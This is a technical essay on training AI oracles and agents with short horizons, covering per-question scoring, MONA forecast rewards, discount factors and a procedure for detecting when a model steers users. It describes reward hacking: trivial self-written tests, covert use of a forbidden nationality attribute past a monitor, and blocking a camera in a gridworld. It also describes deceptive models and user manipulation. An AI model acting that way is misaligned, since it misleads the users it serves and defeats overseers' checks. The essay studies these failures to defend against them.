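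Per-question scoring helps somewhat against several of these. A system with the aim "collect stamps for ever" behaves differently from one that cares only about today whenever it can give up stamps now to get more tomorrow. Each time this happens in training, the long-term aim lowers the system's reward, so training pushes against it. Training also pushes against bargains that lower today's score. But this only works if such choices come up in training. An oracle trained entirely on isolated questions never has a chance to sacrifice one answer for the next, so a long-term aim doesn't lower its reward and could survive unnoticed. Training at γ = 0 on whole conversations, including some in which steering would raise later scores, gives better protection.

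Deception is harder to deal with because the deceptive system scores well today, so setting γ to 0 does not discourage it. But the argument applies only to a system that understands its own training well enough to plan around it, and the post includes no experiment in which this happened.

One commenter on *Non-myopia stories* suggested that many people expect short-term aims by default because training rewards nothing else, and said that nobody had shown longer-term aims arising without an outer loop. Another cited the Q-learning result as an exception. Developers' tuning is also a kind of outer loop, though the post leaves open whether it is strong enough to matter. When OpenAI chose among a handful of GPT-4o versions, it could only select a tendency that training had already produced.

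The doubt is a good reason not to treat γ = 0 as a guarantee, but the reward can still make a difference. In the mortgage conversation, steering raises the oracle's reward by 0.1 when training gives full credit and lowers it by 0.4 when training uses γ = 0. An oracle that acquired long-term aims in some other way would have to keep them despite that penalty, whereas at γ = 1 training would directly reinforce the steering. Krueger and colleagues similarly regard hiding an incentive as an effective way to influence what a system learns, but a fragile one if developers don't know what keeps it hidden.

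They also distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and rewarding it for keeping those preferences fixed. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should be free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. This approach leaves some influence, which a developer has to measure.

### A procedure for detecting steering

An oracle's average score in live use is not enough to detect steering. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows why with an invented example. An old model and a new one both write usable routine emails 90% of the time. The new model's emails are more often excellent, so its users go on to ask it for difficult ones. It succeeds at 70% of these, and the old model at 30%. In the second round, 80 of the new model's 90 remaining users ask for a difficult email, compared with 10 of the old model's 90. The new model's overall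 success rate is then 72.2% and the old model's is 83.3%, although the new model is at least as good at both kinds of email.

Li divides such a difference into two parts:

difference in average score = performance effect + composition effect

The performance effect compares the models' scores on the questions the old model's users asked, and is +4.4 points here. The composition effect is the change in the new model's score from those questions to the ones its own users ask, here −15.6 points. Steering would make the composition effect positive. Li notes that a model could do this by suggesting easy follow-up tasks or by answering in a way that discourages people from attempting hard ones.

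To find out how much steering per-question scoring prevents, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Train γ = 0 and γ = 1 copies of an oracle, as in the test of research help, and keep the untrained starting model as a control.
2. Try the training method on a planted case, with a user simulator that always asks an easy question after a thin answer. Make the gain from steering large. If the γ = 1 copy doesn't learn to give thin answers, the set-up is too weak to detect steering, and good behaviour by the γ = 0 copy means little.
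3. Test both copies in two kinds of session. In one, the questioner reads each answer before choosing the next question. In the other, the questions come from a list written in advance, and each makes sense without the earlier answers.
4. Record the topic and difficulty of every later question and the number of questions in the session. Measure difficulty by how well the starting model answers the question, because a copy's own score mixes difficulty with skill.
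5. Have blind graders check each result against the questioner's own note of what he needed, as in the trial of clarifying questions.
6. Report the results separately for different types of questioner.

The starting model is needed as a control because people change simply by using an assistant, and without it a researcher could mistake those changes for steering. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared personalised language models with one that was not personalised, having 992 people ask for advice daily over five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the models came mainly from repeated exposure, whichever model they used.

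Outside graders matter because a questioner's standards may change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn from people's preferences while also influencing them. An oracle could raise its users' ratings by changing their preferences, without helping them any more.

Suppose a mortgage service runs the test (all figures here are invented). Four-fifths of its customers are experienced borrowers and one-fifth are buying a first home. Some later questions are open, such as whether to fix the rate, and the rest are routine calculations. Open questions make up 60% of the fixed list, the same share as among the questions customers ask the γ = 0 copy.

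| Measure | γ = 0 copy | γ = 1 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, when customers choose | 60% | 30% |
| Score on open questions | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Score on routine questions | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average score, when customers choose | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Average score, fixed questions | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Need met, experienced borrowers | 65% | 70% |
| Need met, first-time buyers | 50% | 25% |
| Need met, all customers | 62% | 61% |

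The γ = 1 copy appears better by 0.09 in live use but is worse by 0.03 on fixed questions. The composition effect is therefore 0.12, and the copy's whole advantage in live use comes from a change in what customers ask. Steering or good clarifying questions could have caused that change, and the scores don't show which.

The last three rows can help distinguish steering from useful guidance. If both groups moved towards routine questions, the move seems to have helped experienced borrowers, who got what they needed more often. First-time buyers got what they needed half as often, as we would expect if they were being steered. The overall figure falls by only one point because the two effects nearly cancel out. For this service, per-question scoring lowers the share of experienced borrowers who get what they need by 5 points and raises the share of first-time buyers who do by 25. Weighted by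 group size, that is 4 points lost and 5 gained, and the company might reasonably care more about the buyers who are easier to mislead.

The researcher needs to recruit small groups separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% among first-time buyers, she needs nearly 400 of them for each copy, which would take about 2,000 sessions if she recruited customers as they came. Longer sessions are a poor substitute for more customers, because later questions depend on earlier answers. In a simplified model, Li finds that extra turns make the estimate less precise when the questioner and the system react strongly to each other.

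The researcher should run the same test on the version the company intends to release, after all tuning is complete. Choosing between versions by their average scores in live sessions would be another outer loop, and it could bring back the incentive that γ = 0 had hidden. If the company instead chooses by scores on fixed questions, no version gets credit for having changed what people ask.

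## Scoring each answer by a judge's forecast of its later value

Setting γ to 0 keeps later scores out of an answer's credit, but the judge can still predict the answer's later effects. When the oracle asks whether the laptop dies while plugged in, the judge could reason that the woman will probably reply, that her reply will show which fault the laptop has, and that the next answer will then solve the problem. The judge could then give the question immediate credit for these predicted effects. This credit is a forecast reward, a judge's estimate of how much an answer will help later, made before seeing the outcome.

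Farquhar and colleagues built MONA around forecast rewards. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, because training looks only one step ahead while the judge looks further. For an answer a in situation x, training maximises

r(x, a) + A(x, a)

where r is the immediate score and A is the forecast reward. Full credit would maximise r(x, a) + W(x, a), so the judge's estimate takes the place of the expected later scores, W.

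The judge can be a person, a model that predicts human ratings or a hand-written formula, but it must set A without observing what the answer led to. Training can wait for the forecast, so producing one could even take a whole research project. The oracle may also explain why its answer is a good idea, although that gives it another way to mislead the judge.

### What a perfect forecast would recover

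MONA's forecast is a kind of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a system towards steps whose benefits come later. In Go, for example, only the final result counts, but a designer could also reward each move by an estimate of how much it improved the player's chance of winning. If those estimates were exact, the player would never need to look more than one move ahead, because the chance of winning after a move already accounts for everything that could follow.

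The same reasoning applies to an oracle. Let W*(x, a) be the expected sum of later scores if the oracle gives the best possible answer to every later question. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if A equals W*, MONA earns as much in total as any long-horizon planner could, because the answer with the highest r + A at each question also has the highest achievable total. The judge can also express the forecast as an improvement on the oracle's prospects before the answer, which subtracts the same amount from every candidate and leaves their order unchanged.

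Any remaining loss comes from errors in the forecast. Suppose A is never wrong by more than ε. The judge might overrate the chosen answer by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so a single choice can lose at most 2ε and a session of n questions at most 2nε. Errors that don't change the order of the candidates cause no loss. In the laptop conversation, guessing scores 0.6 now and 0.5 later, while asking scores 0.2 now and 1.0 later. For training to favour asking, the judge has to forecast that it will be worth at least 0.4 more later. The true difference is 0.5. If the judge forecasts a difference of only 0.3, training favours the guess and the session loses 0.1.

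The proof measures success by total score, which brings back the problem of steering. The mortgage conversation has the same four scores as the laptop one, so a judge who perfectly forecasts the next score will prefer the thin answer that leads the man towards arithmetic, by 1.2 to 1.1. But a judge can read the answers and forecast whether the man will end up knowing which mortgage to take. The thin answer might then get a forecast of 0.1 and the careful one 0.5, for totals of 0.3 and 1.1. A forecast can therefore distinguish the clarifying question from the steering, which no value of γ can do, provided that the judge forecasts the benefit to the questioner and notices when an answer provides none.

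Farquhar and colleagues have a second result for judges who are imperfect, as real ones are. Suppose A is the total an expert would score by answering all the remaining questions herself. A perfectly trained MONA system then scores at least as well as the expert, whereas a system that imitated her perfectly would only match her. At each question, the MONA system can give her answer or a different one that would leave her better off if she answered the rest.

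The method can produce better answers than the judge could, because recognising a good answer is often easier than thinking of one. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, said in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would never have come up with it.

### Moves that no judge would have approved

Some good answers look bad even to experts. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its value surprised the people who would have had to forecast it.

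Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 is the best example. Lee thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and the commentators found it unusual but not foolish. A top player might have rated it fairly well. Filan thought some of the opening moves that Go programs introduced were better examples, since a person may have to play out ten more moves to see why they work. He suggested measuring the lost capability directly by training a Go program on the forecasts of a good amateur and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the proposal and expected that a MONA-trained player could become significantly superhuman while missing some exceptional moves.

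A strange move that wins at Go is a good move because the game has an exact score, but a strange answer that leads to high ratings is harder to interpret. The oracle may have found a better way to help or a weakness in the ratings, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't always tell which. In the air-filter investigation, an oracle trained with MONA would forgo an odd preliminary search whose value no specialist could see, but it would also no longer be rewarded for distorting the definition of absence.

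### Writing tests and then passing them

In the paper's first language-model experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then wrote code, and its score was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. A second copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score.

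Farquhar and colleagues trained the model in two ways using the same scores. Ordinary training rewarded the model's tests based on both their own score and the later code score, while MONA used only the tests' own score, an imperfect forecast of how useful they would be. They measured true performance on separate, high-quality tests that the model never saw.

A hypothetical example shows why the credit matters. Suppose easier tests lower the quality score from 1.0 to 0.7 but raise the share of tests passed from 0.8 to 1.0. Ordinary training subtracts 0.03 from the reward for the lower quality and adds 0.2 for the higher pass rate, while MONA only subtracts the 0.03.

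After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, already in order, and the model's code returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted its input. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward, while MONA did better on the hidden tests.

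Only the credit differed, so this experiment isolates the effect of γ = 0 better than the comparisons of search agents do. Setting γ = 0 improved true performance here. But the researchers designed the task to contain a weakness that a two-step plan could exploit. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because earlier training on similar problems had left it little to learn. Lindner acknowledged that nobody would build a coding assistant this way. The experiment doesn't show how much MONA would reduce performance when the later scores are sound.

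Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too, given that ten copies of a correct test are all correct. Lindner thought the judging model probably gave higher scores to more varied tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers didn't try a judge that scored correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for making the second step easy, but the judge's higher scores for variety may have kept the tests useful.

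Neither method prevents a trick that fits within one step. The model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The length penalty discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step tricks to be easier to detect than plans spread over several steps.

### Loan decisions and a forbidden attribute

In the second experiment, the model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers made nationality predict the correct decision perfectly, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that relied on the applicant's income and expenses would be right 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4.

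The model given ordinary training learned to use nationality covertly, and its measured reward rose above 0.4. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this. Its reward reached roughly 0.4, which was the best possible without using nationality and the result the designers wanted.

MONA reduced capability only slightly, partly because the task was easy. Its reward did not encourage the model to include in the first step the facts that the second would need. Lindner explained that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat almost everything. He agreed that long applications and short summaries would probably have hurt performance. To address this, he would have the judge also rate whether a summary contained the information needed for a good decision, which is a fuller forecast of its later value.

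Farquhar and colleagues also tried a forecast that sounds more objective. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that no longer learns, and used the reward for its decision as the forecast. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it could still influence the frozen model, and it soon learned to write summaries that made the frozen model's decisions depend on nationality. Setting γ to 0 did not prevent this because the immediate reward now included the later result.

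### Six ways to make the forecast

The loan failure explains why Farquhar and colleagues rank forecasts as they do. The more a forecast depends on what actually happens after an answer, the more reward a system can usually earn and the less protection MONA provides. The table lists their six options roughly from most to least safe, with the laptop question as an example.

| Source of the forecast | How it would score the laptop question | Main weakness |
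|---|---|---|
| The judge predicts finishing the task personally | Would the reply help the judge find the fault? | No credit for plans the judge couldn't complete |
| The judge predicts the answer's value if the oracle continues | Will the oracle probably find the fault after the reply? | The judge may predict badly |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | Traders bet on whether the woman's problem gets solved | Predictors may foresee a high score without revealing that a trick produces it |
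| The judge finishes the task in a simulation or for real | The judge continues the conversation, and its result becomes the score | The answer may nudge the judge into completing a trick |
| The oracle finishes the task in a simulation | The oracle continues with a user simulator | Most of MONA's protection disappears |
| The oracle finishes the task for real | The designer waits to see whether the advice worked | This is the same as ordinary training |

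Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be best for the judge to predict an answer's value assuming that the oracle continues. They consider it too restrictive to approve only plans that the judge could carry out alone. They haven't compared all six options in a realistic task.

The scale also helps in judging methods for training models to ask clarifying questions, although the paper doesn't place them on it. Double-turn labels and CollabLLM's simulated conversations both appear to belong with the simulations that the oracle finishes itself, because they credit a reply based on the result of a simulated continuation. Nobody has to foresee why the reply will help.

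That position suggests weak protection, but the danger is limited because the simulated conversations are short and the user's need is fixed before they start. If the final answer has to match that need, the model earns no reward for leading the user to an easier question. The model can still exploit the simulator, for instance by getting hints from simulated users who already know the answer. A judge forecasting how a real person would reply would have no reason to reward that.

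The critic that scored each turn in the coding conversations also seems closer to the unsafe end, because it learned its scores from final results.

### Ngo's objections

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against short-horizon training. Farquhar and colleagues cite his critique, and Filan raised part of it with Lindner.

Ngo objected that training with γ = 0 would often require a supervisor considerably more intelligent than the system. When a system sends an email, a supervisor using ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving a reward. With γ = 0, the supervisor has to judge the email immediately, which requires knowing in advance how well it will work. Ngo accepted that somebody has to make forecasts when the effects lie decades away, since training can't wait that long.

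For an oracle, his objection is strongest within a session. The analyst asks all six questions in one afternoon, so waiting for the result adds little delay, and the judge would learn a good deal from it. Ngo considered a compromise in which the judge waits until the end and then scores each step separately, based on what happened. This makes judging easier, but it also restores the reward for manipulation. If five answers gradually give the judge a false impression, all five get higher scores.

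Ngo also argued that a short horizon doesn't in itself prevent long-term planning. Let M(x, a) be any score that a judge might give under one-step training. Define a new reward by subtracting the best score available at the next question:

R(x, a) = M(x, a) − max M(x′, a′)

where x′ is the next situation and a′ ranges over the possible answers to it. Suppose training gives full credit for R, and the oracle answers every later question as well as possible. Each subtracted term then cancels the M that follows it, and the total is just M(x, a). Full-credit training on R therefore favours the same answers as one-step training on M. If the system needs to think about the distant future to earn a high M, it has the same reason to do so under either method.

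Defenders of short-horizon training largely accept this, but they reply that designers' mistakes do different amounts of damage under the two methods. A small flaw in a reward for outcomes can let a disastrous plan score well, however odd its steps look. If a judge scores the steps instead, the plan scores well only if the judge approves of each one. The equivalence doesn't answer this point, because designers are unlikely to write the peculiar reward R.

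The objection does identify a risk that MONA adds to plain per-question scoring. The oracle may come to pursue the distant effects that the judge rewards. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. His claim covers short episodes designed to encourage long-term optimisation.

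Ngo's final objection is that a judge can be fooled by the future it imagines. He described a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with pro-AI propaganda planned for later chapters. To score the first paragraph, the judge imagines the rest of the book. The judge may then reward the opening that leads to this book, either because the propaganda persuades the judge or because the judge sees only that the book will sell.

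Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn the highest reward under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it. A system would usually have to be planning the manipulation already, because its early steps wouldn't look better to the judge than honest ones. Filan wasn't fully convinced. He imagined a system that happens to make a mildly intoxicating chemical. If the judge approves now because they expect to feel good and approve of it later, training will favour slightly stronger versions each time. Lindner had no general answer to this, but doubted it would be common.

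They agreed that MONA fails when the judge foresees the high score a trick would bring but doesn't recognise the trick. If the judge doesn't foresee the score, the first step towards the trick gets no extra credit. If the judge foresees both the score and the trick, the judge can disapprove. Lindner thought a person would rarely foresee the score without recognising the trick, although a prediction market might.

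There is little evidence on how often judges make this kind of mistake. In a simple gridworld, random errors in the forecast did less harm than Lindner had expected, but he called random noise a fairly benign case. A judge who consistently overrates fluent or confident answers could do more harm, because the model can learn to exploit a consistent error during training.

### Whether current systems need it

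In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train then-current systems with MONA. They thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes of their use too low, to justify losing good strategies that people couldn't foresee. They recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. Training against a weak monitor can teach a system to evade it, which they compared to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

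That advice depends on the systems available when they gave it, and they expected the balance to change as capabilities grew. They wanted to understand the method before developers had to rely on it. For an oracle service, the exception could apply first to users who are easy to mislead, such as the first-time buyers.

Lindner pointed out that chat assistants are usually trained on ratings of single replies, which already resembles MONA. For them, adopting MONA would mainly mean asking raters to consider what each reply will lead to. The training of agents for longer tasks would change more. Lindner gave the example of letting an agent work for an hour and then judging whether its approach was promising, whereas ordinary training would wait a day and score the finished result.

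He said the project had not produced the realistic demonstrations its authors originally wanted, and that better models and training methods had since made such demonstrations easier. He hoped researchers would start with a task for which they wanted the best possible agent, then compare ways of forecasting on that task.

### Scoring a clarifying question and a hint

Suppose a designer uses a forecast reward for the laptop conversation. The judge sees the woman's message and the candidate replies, but not what she says next. To score the question about whether the laptop is plugged in, the judge writes down her possible answers and what the oracle would do after each. If the laptop dies only when unplugged, the battery is the likely cause. If it also dies when plugged in, the oracle should look for the cause of the crashes. The question is worth asking because the advice depends on her answer.

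The judge estimates that 95% of people would reply and that the oracle would then score 1.0, which gives a forecast of 0.95. Adding the question's immediate score of 0.2 gives a total of 1.15. The guess has an immediate score of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.5, for a total of 1.10. If fewer than 90% of people replied, the guess would score higher, so the judge needs some information about how questioners behave as well as about laptops.

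A question can sound expert without being useful. The oracle might ask when the woman bought the laptop, although it would give the same advice whatever she said. Writing out the possible replies shows that none of them would change the next step. A harder case is "Would you like instructions for replacing the battery?" She will probably say yes, and the oracle can then write excellent instructions. A judge who forecasts the next answer's score will approve the question even though the battery may be fine, so the judge has to forecast whether the laptop will work.

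For the pupil adding up the prime factors of 85,085, the judge should forecast whether she could solve the 34,034 problem alone. Suppose the forecast is 0.2 if the oracle gives her the solution and 0.6 if it asks which small prime she would try first. If the immediate helpfulness scores are 0.9 and 0.3, giving the solution still has the higher total, 1.1 to 0.9. Adding a forecast isn't enough when the immediate score favors the wrong response by a larger margin, here 0.6 against 0.4. The designer could raise the forecast's weight to more than 1.5 times its present value, or drop the helpfulness score and reward only the forecast.

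Judges are easier to fool about hints than about clarifying questions. A teacher may admire an elegant hint that the pupil can't use, or mistake a refusal to help for good teaching. In the tutoring experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the language-model judges apparently couldn't tell whether hints worked.

A designer can look for such errors by collecting the judge's forecasts on sessions led by human tutors or an older, fixed system, and comparing them with students' later test results. Because the oracle didn't lead these sessions, this check doesn't give it credit for its own outcomes. If the designer instead keeps correcting the judge with results from the oracle's own sessions, those results will gradually influence the reward.

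## Choosing a horizon or a discount factor

A forecast reward works only where a judge can foresee the benefit. For benefits that nobody foresees, a designer can credit an answer with actual later scores but limit how much they count. A cut-off counts the scores for the next M questions in full and ignores the rest, while a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later scores without removing them. Setting M or γ to 0 gives per-question scoring, and raising it moves the reward towards full credit.

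### How a cut-off differs from a discount

Planning programs often convert a discount factor into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 10 for γ = 0.9, but the two are not equivalent. In a long session at γ = 0.9, about 35% of the weight on later questions falls beyond the tenth. The eleventh later question still counts for 31% of its undiscounted value, while a cut-off at M = 10 gives it no weight.

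A discount does limit how far ahead a single later gain can be and still make up for a loss now, because scores have a maximum. Suppose no score can exceed 1 and γ is 0.75. An answer that scores 0.3 lower now can recover the loss from a single later score only if that score comes within four questions. If the loss is just 0.01, the later score can be 16 questions away. Under a discount, manipulation can therefore reach much further ahead when it lowers the current score only slightly, whereas a cut-off sets the same limit regardless of the loss.

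Farquhar and colleagues combine the two controls in a formula they call M-step myopia. For question t, training looks for the answer with the highest expected value of

rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γᴹ·rₜ₊ₘ + Aₜ₊ₘ₊₁

The formula counts the present score and the next M scores, then adds a judge's forecast A for the question after that. Setting γ to 1 gives a pure cut-off, and setting M to the length of the session gives a pure discount.

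Scores outside the window can still affect training indirectly. Suppose M = 2, so the credit for answer 1 covers scores 1 to 3 and the credit for answer 3 covers scores 3 to 5. If the oracle learns to sacrifice score 3 to raise score 5, the credit for answer 1 changes too, even though score 5 lies outside its window. Farquhar and colleagues give this caveat for M greater than 1. They find the effect hard to predict but expect it to be more benign than rewarding the whole session. In the formula, M counts only later questions, so the same reasoning applies from M = 1, where score 3 affects the training of answer 2.

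A longer window doesn't always produce a higher total either. In a three-step example from the same paper, an agent that considers one step takes a path worth 91, while an agent that considers two steps takes a path worth −91. A window of M questions also doesn't rule out every trick that takes more than M questions. The opening moves of a long trick may happen to score well within the window, and the oracle then needs less foresight to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues think such an accident is much less dangerous than training that directly rewards the whole trick.

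### Three replies that pay off later

Suppose a student spends a long evening asking an oracle physics questions. She wants to know how far a ball will travel but leaves out the angle of the throw. The oracle could reply in four ways:

- **Direct answer.** It assumes an angle and scores 0.4.
- **Clarifying question.** It asks for the angle. The judge deducts 0.05 for the extra turn and gives no credit for the question, so the reply scores −0.05. The next answer solves the problem and adds 0.9.
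- **Steering.** It makes the subject sound too hard for her and scores 0.1. She asks slightly easier questions for the rest of the evening, which adds 0.1 to every later score.
- **Hint.** It suggests treating horizontal and vertical motion separately and scores 0.1. Five questions later, the idea helps her to pose a problem that the oracle would otherwise have got wrong, which adds 1.0.

An alternative beats the direct answer when its discounted gains exceed what it loses. The clarifying question loses 0.45 and gains 0.9γ, so γ must exceed 0.5. The hint loses 0.3 and gains γ⁵, so γ must exceed 0.79. Steering also loses 0.3. If the session has no fixed end, it gains 0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ), so γ must exceed 0.75. With only ten questions to come, the threshold rises to about 0.76.

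With a cut-off and no discount, steering gains 0.1 × M, which equals the loss from steering at M = 3 and exceeds it from M = 4.

| Reply | Given up now | Later gain | Pays with a discount if | Pays with a cut-off if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.45 | 0.9 on the next question | γ > 0.50 | M ≥ 1 |
| Steering | 0.30 | 0.1 on every later question | γ > 0.75 | M ≥ 4 |
| Hint | 0.30 | 1.0 five questions later | γ > 0.79 | M ≥ 5 |

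A designer who only wants to reward clarifying questions can use any γ between 0.5 and 0.75, or an M of 1 or 2, without rewarding steering. But the hint has a higher threshold than steering in both columns, so neither a discount factor nor a cut-off alone can reward the hint without also rewarding steering.

Using both a horizon and a discount factor leaves a narrow range of settings that favor the hint but not steering. At M = 5, steering loses all its gains beyond the fifth question, and a γ between 0.79 and 0.83 shrinks the remaining gains below 0.3. The hint still beats the direct answer, but at γ = 0.8 it scores only 0.03 higher, and steering scores only 0.03 lower. Few judges score consistently enough for a designer to rely on differences that small.

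The gap widens if steering is less effective. If steering adds only 0.05 to each later score, it is rewarded when γ exceeds 0.86 or M is at least 7, while the hint's thresholds stay the same. Any γ between 0.79 and 0.86, or an M of 5 or 6, now rewards the hint but not the steering. These ranges depend on how effective the steering is, so a designer can't choose a horizon by studying helpful answers alone.

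A horizon separates effects by their delay and size, regardless of whether they serve the questioner. Suppose the reply that adds 0.1 to every later score had instead taught the student to state all the relevant quantities in her questions. That reply would be good teaching, but its thresholds would still be 0.75 and 4. So a horizon short enough to exclude this kind of steering can also exclude the fading of support.

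The forecast in the M-step formula can avoid this problem. With M = 2 and no discount, steering totals 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is less than the direct answer's 0.4. If the judge sees the hint's value and adds a forecast of 0.4, the hint totals 0.5. Actual scores then cover the short delays, where the judge gains most from seeing what happened, and the forecast covers the long ones. However, the judge makes the forecast after the window. The oracle gains if the conversation looks promising to the judge by then, so it has M more answers in which to create a false impression.

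### Why a discount discourages extra questions

In the physics example, one clarifying question was enough. Suppose the student has also left out the speed and the height of the throw, and the oracle has to ask about each separately. Each question scores −0.05, and the solution then scores 0.9, three turns after the first question. The total is

−0.05 × (1 + γ + γ²) + 0.9γ³

This exceeds 0.4 only when γ is above about 0.84, and at those values steering also yields a net gain. With a cut-off at M = 3, the three questions and the solution total 0.75, while steering yields no net gain. A cut-off can therefore work where a discount fails when help takes several turns to complete.

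*ProCredit* calls this effect a length tax. Its models scored lower with γ = 0.95 than with γ = 1. With γ = 0.95, its 4-billion-parameter models took 9% fewer turns than models trained by a standard method with no such discount, and its 9-billion-parameter models took 20% fewer.

The effect can appear suddenly as the discount factor γ rises. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two simulated agents that can gather information before they act, one that plans only for reward and one that also values reducing its uncertainty. At γ = 0.9 they behaved identically, making about six observations in a diagnosis task. At γ = 0.99 the agent that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in another. Most of the change came between 0.95 and 0.99. In a task that needed only one kind of observation, both agents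 succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ tested.

The best discount has differed between experiments with language models. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on text-based games and found that any γ below 1 hurt performance. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write and repeatedly improve code for graphics processors, got its best results over eight turns with γ = 0.4. At that setting, a score two turns ahead counts for 16% of its full value, and a score four turns ahead for less than 3%.

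Kevin also tested γ = 0, which credits each turn with only the score of its own code, as per-question scoring does. This failed to reward early versions that were poor but led to fast code later. The researchers then tried giving every turn the best score from the whole attempt, but that ignored what each turn had contributed. A modest discount factor was enough here, probably because each version of the code gets its own score and many improvements show up within a turn or two.

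Sometimes a designer wants longer interactions to earn less reward. *Progress-SQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries and correct them after feedback, but tested it on its first attempt. Without the discount, late corrections earned as much as early ones, and the model came to rely on long chains of corrections. Training became unstable and its first attempts got worse. A low γ would likewise encourage a good first answer from an oracle whose users rarely stay for a second.

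None of these values transfers directly to another service, because γ applies per step and steps differ in length. If an agent takes five actions to answer one question, a γ of 0.95 per action amounts to 0.77 per question, which is just high enough to make steering worthwhile in the physics example.

### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon on a longer task in a simple simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid containing two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an honest agent delivers one box. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then deliver both. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so this is a clear case of multi-step reward hacking.

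For the forecast, the researchers calculated how well a perfectly honest agent would do from each position. They then added random errors of different sizes and tried horizons from 1 to 50. Their horizon includes the current move, so a horizon of 1 corresponds to M = 0 here.

With accurate forecasts, the agent delivered one box at the shortest horizon and increasingly blocked the camera as the horizon grew. With noisy forecasts, it often failed to deliver anything at short horizons, delivered one box at intermediate horizons, and blocked the camera at long ones. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without reward hacking, but it had to be longer than with accurate forecasts.

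The researchers also tried removing the forecast. The agent then needed a longer horizon to deliver even one box, because it had no other guidance towards the hole. But it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy forecasts did. If a judge's forecasts are mostly noise, it may therefore be better to have no forecast, at least where the designer can lengthen the horizon instead.

An intermediate horizon works in Camera Dropbox because the honest plan of pushing one box into the hole takes fewer moves than the trick of blocking the camera and pushing in two. In the physics example, the clarifying question is also shorter than steering, but the hint isn't. When the researchers enlarged the grid, both plans took longer and the pattern stayed much the same. When they changed the boxes so that blocking the camera took two or three of them, longer horizons became safe. They point out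 that a designer wouldn't normally know how many steps a trick needs and would have to estimate cautiously.

The experiment is also limited because its main method calculates the best sequence of moves within each window, as if every later move in that window were chosen to maximize the same total. It therefore leaves out the indirect influence of scores beyond the window, which could matter when a designer trains a language model with M above 0.

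*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the data that Farquhar and colleagues released from a version with a small neural network. The agent given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast but come from the original runs, not new ones.

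Heath then replaced the perfect forecast with a learned one. Two models estimated the probability that a move belonged to honest behaviour and the probability that it belonged to the trick, and the difference was the reward. In short trials at horizons of 1 and 4, no agent with a learned forecast returned to heavy reward hacking. But the best of them behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, because it usually failed to finish the task. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely deliver one box is unlikely to manage a trick with two, so the absence of heavy hacking is only weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe. The trials also can't show which horizon works best with learned forecasts.

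### How much value a lower discount can lose

Mathematicians have studied a related problem, in which later rewards really matter at one discount factor but a planner uses a lower one. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, γ the one used for planning and R the largest possible reward at any step. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, prove that an otherwise perfect planner loses at most

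R · (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

The bound is the value of earning the maximum reward R at every step under the true discount factor, R/(1 − γ₀), minus the value under the lower one, R/(1 − γ). Some problems reach this bound exactly, so tightening it requires more assumptions about the problem.

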